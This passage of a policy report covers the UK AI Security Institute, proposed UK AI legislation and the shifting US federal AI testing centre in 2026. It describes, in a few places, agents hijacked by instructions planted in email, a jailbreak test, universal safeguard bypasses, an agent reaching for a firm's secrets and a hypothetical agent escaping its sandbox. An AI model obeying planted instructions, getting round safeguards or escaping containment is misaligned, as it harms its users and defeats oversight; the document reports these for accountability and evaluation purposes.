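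In the letter's central forecast, the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them if development continued on its current course. They were firmer that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Even if self-improvement is far away, a government that expects stronger models should want to know whether the safeguards will work on them.

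The institute had some measurements to support its concern. A year earlier it had published two years of test results, which DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks they could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These results are good evidence of rapid progress in hacking but less direct evidence about self-improvement, because a cyber task has a clear end point that a computer can score, while much of AI research involves deciding which question to pursue.

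Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day, and quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He told them the world was nearing a "tipping point" and announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair.

He also proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

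1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

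In early December 2026 the compact was still a proposal. The third guardrail may be the hardest to secure, since it would require developers and the governments behind them to give outsiders access. Britain had just found with Mythos 5.1 that it could not count on such access, and in September Donald Trump had called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". For the moment Burnham was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation, so access remained voluntary.

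### Influence without powers

Before Burnham took office, *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, by the journalist Rowland Manthorpe, found that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By the end of November, Burnham was reading the institute's conclusions to MPs and taking personal charge of the subject. The institute's reputation may have contributed to this change.

But Burnham had started to act earlier. By 9 September he had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, and on 22 September he promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. In the week before the letter, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though the investigation had not finished. On 28 November, the day before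 the letter's date, he questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised".

The letter's contribution was probably narrower than the sequence of events suggests. The attack made AI urgent, but as a cybersecurity problem, which a prime minister could have answered with better defences alone. The institute supplied the argument about losing control of AI. It had more standing to make that argument than a developer, which has a commercial interest when it warns about its own products, or a campaign group, which has not tested the unreleased models. This fits Carpenter's account of how agencies earn influence.

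The institute's influence on developers is harder to measure. OpenAI let it test Astra although no law required it to. Across two generations of models, the time the institute's staff needed to find a universal way around the safeguards rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. The institute's fault reports must explain some of that improvement, but the companies also had commercial reasons to fix their products. Every system the institute tested still had some weakness. No developer is widely known to have postponed a launch because the institute objected.

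### Close to No 10, close to the developers

Some of the institute's influence comes from access to the prime minister, but that closeness has a drawback. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser before he ran the institute. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, so she both helped produce the evidence and advised on what to do about it. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was stepping back for personal reasons and becoming the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her new roles still link the two bodies, though she no longer holds both full-time jobs.

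Such people can get a finding to Downing Street quickly, but whether it reaches anyone else may depend on Downing Street. Burnham wanted the November letter published, and it served his plans for the G20. A letter that embarrassed him would be a better test of the institute's freedom to publish, but no such letter is known.

The institute has been slower to respond to Parliament. On 7 September the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The date it eventually offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. This may only have been poor administration, but because the institute has no statute, it has particular reason to maintain good relations with the MPs who might one day pass one.

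The institute's ties to developers are just as close. It recruits from them and needs their permission to do its best-known work, and people who helped to create it have gone to work for them. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that as prime minister he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak to organise the Bletchley summit and later advised the government on AI, also took a post at Anthropic. In a letter, the chair of another UK parliamentary committee called Clifford's post a "global lobbying role" and asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Neither man ran the institute's tests, so these moves are weak evidence of bias in its results, but they give Anthropic advisers who know how the government works.

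The institute's publications are evidence against this. It reported Astra's simulated attacks while it still needed access to OpenAI's next model, and it wrote openly about Mythos 5. Anthropic refused to share Mythos 5.1, but according to de Zoete the company had excluded every organisation outside the United States, which would explain the refusal without any retaliation for the Mythos 5 report. Self-censorship would be much harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare the published reports with the private ones.

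*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. The institute has little legal protection if it makes mistakes. Ministers renamed it in 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026 without an act of Parliament, and a later prime minister could close it the same way.

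## Britain's attempt to add legal powers

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do this. Ministers had instead added a clause about AI agents to a cybersecurity bill that was still before Parliament, and a Commons committee was asking for a regulator that could stop a model's release.

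### The postponed AI bill

Ministers at first meant to legislate quickly. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans, promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but named no bill. That November Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Such a law would have secured the institute's access to models and given it some protection from ministers.

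In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June, it reported, Kyle was planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright and could not arrive before 2026. Copyright made agreement harder, since musicians and publishers wanted payment for the works that developers train on. By November the bill was expected in mid-2026, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of tougher rules blamed the delay on "competing priorities".

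Ministers also argued, as a matter of principle, that existing law already applies to AI. When a peer asked in February 2026 whether cybersecurity law was keeping up with AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra began her answer, recorded in Hansard, with the rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety. The argument has some merit, because a medical regulator knows better than a general AI office what a diagnostic tool is likely to get wrong.

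But those regulators oversee particular uses of AI, and none is responsible for a model before its release. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found that regulators could neither test an AI system before release nor block one that posed unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee wanted a single statutory body to oversee AI companies, with the power to impose sanctions.

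At that autumn's Labour conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave another reason for waiting. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on its own material or on licensed material, and one that copies without permission usually risks a civil lawsuit, not a prosecution. A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that British hospitals and banks use models that American companies trained in America, which obstacles to training in Britain do not affect.

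Within days Narayan sounded more willing. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech on 12 October, reported in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. He also disclosed that the government had spent several weeks in talks with the companies and Washington "to retain access" for the institute, which was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Those talks may explain some of the hesitation. Ministers valued this access, but others could end it, and they could not be sure it would survive a law the companies disliked.

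### Guardrails for Growth

On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, four of which concern what a public body can do. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, has summarised the list.

The first is access to models, which no British body can demand by law. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that another Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The new report proposes requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access".

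Even with access, someone has to check developers' claims. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether it has met it. The committee wants them to prove their claims to outsiders, and to do so again whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. Without repeat checks, a developer could pass a test and then alter the product.

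The committee also found no general duty to report incidents or near misses. Former employees described contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking up, so the report recommends protected channels for whistleblowers alongside compulsory reporting by companies.

The last of the four is the proposed regulator's power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee insisted that these powers apply during development. The July attack on Hugging Face supports that position because it happened during an evaluation, and a regulator that examined models only before launch could have acted too late.

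The power to stop a launch would be hard to use until somebody defines an unacceptable risk, and the committee also lists the lack of such definitions as a weakness. It would leave that decision to ministers, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the result. If the regulator blocked a launch, the company could lose a great deal of money each week and would probably go to court, where officials would need a clearer standard than "too dangerous". AI evaluators have no standard as simple as the fourteen-day rule for embryos.

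### One body or two

The committee wants the new regulator to be separate from the institute. The main practical reason is that the institute's best tests depend on a developer's help, and the developer's lawyers would advise it to help less if the institute could use the results to block a launch. The institute also helps developers repair the faults it finds, so if it approved models, it would sometimes be judging the results of its own advice. America's Atomic Energy Commission had a similar but more serious conflict, because it had to promote the reactors it licensed.

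The best argument against a separate regulator is that it would have to recruit from the institute or from the same small pool of specialists. The institute's testing would suffer if the regulator hired its people, but without them the regulator's officials would have to take the institute's findings on trust and then defend them in court. The LabourList article called for the institute itself to become the regulator because the expertise was already there. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the cybersecurity bill on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

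Separating the institute from the regulator may not protect developers' cooperation either. The regulator would have little to act on without the institute's evidence, so the institute would have to pass it on. Developers who knew this would have nearly the same reason to hold back as if the institute could block the launch itself. A statute could compel some access, but compelling an engineer in California to be helpful is much harder. A developer might also launch later in Britain than elsewhere, and the institute would then lose its early look at the model.

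The voluntary system is already insecure, which weakens the worry about cooperation. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing even though Britain had no AI regulator to discourage it from cooperating. A legal duty to provide access before a British release would at least set a minimum, and the institute could still negotiate for more. The shortage of staff is a harder objection to answer. A small regulator could commission tests from the institute instead of duplicating its laboratory, but it would then depend on a body that ministers can reorganise at will.

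### A clause in the cybersecurity bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began with a narrower purpose, updating 2018 rules that protect services such as energy, water and health. It extends those rules to data centres and outside IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. In January 2026 the minister defended the bill's "tight" scope in the Commons, arguing that essential services should come first because their failure could put lives at immediate risk (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*).

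Members of both Houses proposed amendments to the bill that dealt with AI. Alex Sobel, an MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk". Eleven MPs supported him but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government also rejected a similar proposal from Lord Clement-Jones. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone from building or misusing it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. That is true of a model running abroad, but it is a poor argument against letting ministers turn off a dangerous system in a British data centre, as Sobel's amendment would have done. In August Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill covered chatbots,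 according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Narayan's October statement was milder. He said he was considering how to identify near misses and how to protect essential services from AI that escapes human control, and he promised to discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of those services. The government tabled its own amendment a week later, on 19 October according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

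Commentators disagree about how much the amendment allows. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The two descriptions are compatible if an inspection is one way of gathering information after an incident, but they would differ greatly in practice if ministers could inspect a company before anything had gone wrong. Smith opposes the clause and Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks it is too weak, so Smith has a reason to stress its breadth and Miller its limits.

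The clause could reach foreign developers through their customers. Smith writes that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier", wherever it is based. The same could happen to the developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, if the customer built its own system on the model. Enforcement would be easier against OpenAI or Anthropic, which have offices in London, than against a developer with no staff or property in Britain.

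Even a broad version of the clause might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because ministers would have needed some link to an essential service and the attack involved no British hospital or power station. The clause also does little about near misses, although Narayan had named them as a concern a week before the government tabled it. Miller says one of his company's agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems until the company's defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, the bill would let the company decide whether to report the attempt.

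Parliament had little time to examine the clause. Smith pointed out that the government had introduced it at the last main stage for amendments. Smith expected the only real chance to scrutinise it to be on Monday 26 October, a week after the government tabled it. MPs did debate the bill again after the Lords had added the clause. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

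The bill had apparently not become law by the start of December. ITPro called it "upcoming" on 1 December, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the government planned to pass it. Once it passes, ministers will have to consult industry and write much of the detail in secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely and can rarely amend. In *Expert commentary what the cyber security resilience bill means for organisations today*, NCC Group expects the new regulations to be fully in force by 2028–29.

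### Do rules delay new models?

Smith's other objection is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that "regulatory friction" is already delaying them. Her evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI compared when 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 became available in the United States, the EU and the UK. It used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

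Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These 68 cases apparently count a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. Image, audio and video tools met more obstacles than text tools. Meta had the highest rate of any company, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK.

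This is reasonable evidence that regulation contributed to many of the delays, but not proof that it caused them. The public sources are often company statements, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator than admit that its product was not ready. The study also cannot show when the same models would have arrived under different rules. Its most useful comparison is between Britain and the EU, which have similar data protection laws but different rates of delay. The researchers attribute the difference to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If they are right, a British AI regulator could avoid some delays by explaining early what it expects.

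The study provides little evidence on how much a frontier safety law in particular would delay releases. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the powers to enforce them began after the period ended. Smith's 7% also covers eight years and gives a minor image tool the same weight as a flagship model. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's index. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that was late in Britain or the EU, and they suggested that American national security controls might now be the greater barrier.

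## The US federal testing centre: created, renamed and moved towards the White House

The US government's testing body has had less money than the British one and no more legal protection. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has never had a statute of its own. By November 2026 it had no permanent director, and its senior staff were reportedly answering to the White House.

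### An office inside the standards agency

President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The department could create the institute without a vote in Congress, and engineers already trusted NIST as technically neutral. But a later Commerce Secretary could also redirect or close the institute without a vote.

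Biden's order separately required the developers of the largest models to tell the department about their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because the department had created it, but the reporting duty ended, and the government had to rely on companies to share information voluntarily.

The centre was short of money from the start. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki, says its first budget was $10 million in March 2024. Congress again provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of what the British institute gets, by the estimate in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

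In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and research on what the models can do and how to secure them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. The terms of access can therefore depend on the Commerce Secretary as well as the company.

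The centre's one other source of leverage is federal purchasing. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models before the government buys them. This gives developers that want federal customers a commercial reason to cooperate, though only for the products they are selling.

### What the new names changed

The centre's purpose changed when it was renamed in 2025. In an announcement partly reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would also review foreign AI systems and represent the United States in international discussions.

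The centre continued to test for dangerous capabilities, but it now also had several jobs that serve the industry. In March 2026 NIST gave its advisers a list of the centre's five focus areas, which did not include the word "safety" (NIST, 2026). The areas were spreading AI through the American economy, creating conditions abroad that favour American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

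The centre got its third name after Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). This time the centre's work seems hardly to have changed. Its mandate still opens by making it industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The only change to that sentence from the older version in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* is that "SI" has replaced "AI".

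NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the rest of the current mandate. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It looks for back doors in foreign models and is also meant to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

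That last task gives the centre a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, since the centre neither funds nor approves models. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in an American model that European officials were considering restricting, publishing the result would serve the public but also give those officials an argument that the centre is supposed to resist.

### April to July 2026: two directors leave

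In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days, the Associated Press reports. Chris Fall took over the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director after about three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A department official said that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. This is plausible, since he had been advising the deputy secretary and was a natural stopgap, but the department had no successor ready. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

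The centre's workload grew during Fall's short time in charge. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order also told officials to write a framework for the tests, and the White House reportedly finished it on time. But by early August the White House had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

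The framework stayed secret into the autumn. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

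Meanwhile the administration was restricting access to some models, which the testing centre had no power to do. In June it blocked foreign users from Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited the public release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about this "black-box" process. They argued that foreign customers who feared sudden interruptions might switch to Chinese models, and they wanted Congress to put the testing process into law.

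### June to August: the published assessments

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Hsiao (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the newspaper relied on several unnamed people. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by November the Associated Press was describing the halt as a fact.

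The halt was not complete, at least in June. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, six days after Hsiao's article. The instruction may have taken effect later or exempted Chinese models. An exemption would suit the centre's mandate, but it would leave Americans with few official findings about the models they mostly use.

The centre also kept publishing advice. In October it worked with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to issue ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents get out of control during training or testing. They include notifying the government and making sure an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This advice is useful after the summer's incidents, but it does not help a hospital or a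 bank judge which model is safer to buy.

An earlier report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, shows what such buyers could once learn. The centre published it on 30 September 2025. The report compares three leading models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. The centre did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its models because the company publishes their weights.

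One set of tests measured "agent hijacking". An agent that reads its user's email will eventually read a message from an attacker, which may tell it to abandon the user's task and send a password. The evaluators planted such instructions in a simulated environment and counted how often each agent followed them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malicious software.

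The evaluators also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around a model's training to refuse. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The security results were valuable because a company choosing an AI agent could hardly have produced them itself. Other parts of the report were out of date or open to dispute. The centre found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but DeepSeek had released a newer model the day before and cut its prices by more than half. The centre also counted how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, which requires someone to decide what counts as one. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the findings to declare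 that American AI was far ahead. None of this makes the hijacking result wrong, but because the findings in the centre's best-known report were what Lutnick wanted to hear, they don't show whether the centre could publish something unwelcome.

The centre had also reported on pre-release tests of American models, including in joint reports with the British institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Such tests seem to have continued in 2026, given the White House's request that September for American authorities to test first, but the public can no longer read the results.

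### October and November: who the centre answers to

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. An unnamed senior Commerce official said Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said it could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

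Four weeks later the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

The two accounts agree on the direction and seem to rely on different sources, so some shift probably took place, though its extent is less certain. The centre has not formally moved, and in late November NIST still presented it as part of its own organisation. An informal reporting line can matter as much as a formal one to an employee who wants to keep their job, and it leaves no document for Congress to examine.

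### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

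Trump said the Force's purpose was to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* also notes that he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

In November the White House said that Trump had formally established the Force. The September order reportedly dealt with terminology, and the best account of the Force's duties comes from a charter that the White House had not released. The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained copies of the charter, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying a Deutsche Welle report.

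The charter gives the Force 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The report is due in February 2027 at the earliest, counting from Trump's announcement. The Force will look at threats to banks, energy, transport, farming and the water supply. It may also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

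Such a law would fill a gap, but the Force could only recommend it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes nothing that would give the Force power to demand documents or delay a release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the plan had no backing from Congress, and Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard about it beforehand.

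The Force also complicates the argument for moving the testing centre. Clayton reportedly leads it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kratsios and Cairncross are not among them. The move may therefore have brought the centre's officials closer to the White House but not to the person Trump put in charge of AI.

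### The bill to put the centre into law

A statute would make the centre harder to close. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish it in law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

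Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" for all the work the centre would have to do, Roll Call reports. He proposed an amendment to give it $100 million a year, more than the British institute receives, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed lifting the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress.

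The unanimous vote is encouraging because it shows that members who disagree about regulating AI can still agree that the government should understand it. They could agree partly because the bill requires little of developers. It would secure the office and raise its budget, but testing would remain voluntary, as far as the published descriptions show. Such a law also would not have prevented the year's other troubles unless it specified who may dismiss the director and what the centre must publish.

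The bill does not appear to have gone further by early December. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

A second route also became harder. Obernolte and Trahan had been drafting a wider bill that combined a statute for the centre with safety rules for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was reworking their FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would block only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models.

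The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, so her version may have the better chance of passing Congress, though Trump could still veto it.

### An older agency with powers of its own

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not need new legislation to open an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that an FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that it had been under way for weeks.

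Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. The law it enforces forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices without naming any technology. The commission can demand documents and testimony, and courts can enforce those demands. It can also order companies to report on how they work, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. It used that power on AI companies in January 2024, to examine their investments and partnerships, and again in September 2025, to ask about chatbots that act as companions for children.

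Suppose a developer promises customers that it tests its agents in a sealed environment, and an agent then gets out through a connection somebody left open. The testing centre could ask what happened. The FTC wouldn't need the company's consent to demand the engineers' messages or, if the promise was false, to bring a case for deception.

The FTC's general powers have drawbacks. The commission usually acts after harm has occurred, and its cases can take years. A developer that made few promises is harder to accuse of deception. The commission also has no laboratory for testing frontier models, so it would need outside experts to judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable. The centre's evaluators could advise the FTC's investigators, but developers might then be less willing to cooperate with the centre, as might happen in Britain if the institute passed evidence to a regulator.

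The FTC is not well protected from the president either. Its five commissioners are meant to come from both parties, but Trump dismissed the two Democrats in March 2025. Ferguson chairs the commission while it investigates the developers, and he is also helping to lead a Force whose stated purpose is American leadership in AI.

### Politicised findings or a president's attention

Critics of the centre's move fear that the White House could alter or withhold its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also worries about treating model safety as a matter of national security. He told the Associated Press that this approach favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

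Others think closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The practical argument for the move is also reasonable, since officials can easily forget a technical office elsewhere in government. In June they had to decide quickly who could use Anthropic's newest models, and they would have needed evaluators who could explain what those models did. Britain's institute gained from its access to Downing Street.

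Andy Burnham, who leads the government that sets the British institute's budget, wanted its warning published. Congress sets the American centre's budget. From January the centre will depend for money on Democrats who may see it as an arm of Trump's White House, so moving closer to the president could cost it funding. The president's attention may also be unwelcome if the centre's evaluators have alarming results to report.

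No one has publicly shown that the White House changed a finding. The closest thing to evidence is the reported order to stop publishing, which came four months before the reported move. If the Commerce official's account is right, Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited to help run the centre by the time of the order, but Lutnick could have given it without them. He is a political appointee whom Trump can dismiss. Being part of NIST placed the centre alongside respected colleagues and gave it a habit of publishing, but neither limited what a cabinet secretary could order.

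The centre could give the White House all its findings immediately and, like the British institute, publish them after the developer has had time to act on them. Publishing would also help it earn the kind of reputation Carpenter describes. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but a testing body also needs to be well regarded outside the companies it tests.

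So far the critics have the stronger case. The public can no longer see the results, and in early November the centre still had a budget of $10 million a year and an acting director who also ran another agency.

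## The EU AI Office: legal powers first, staff later

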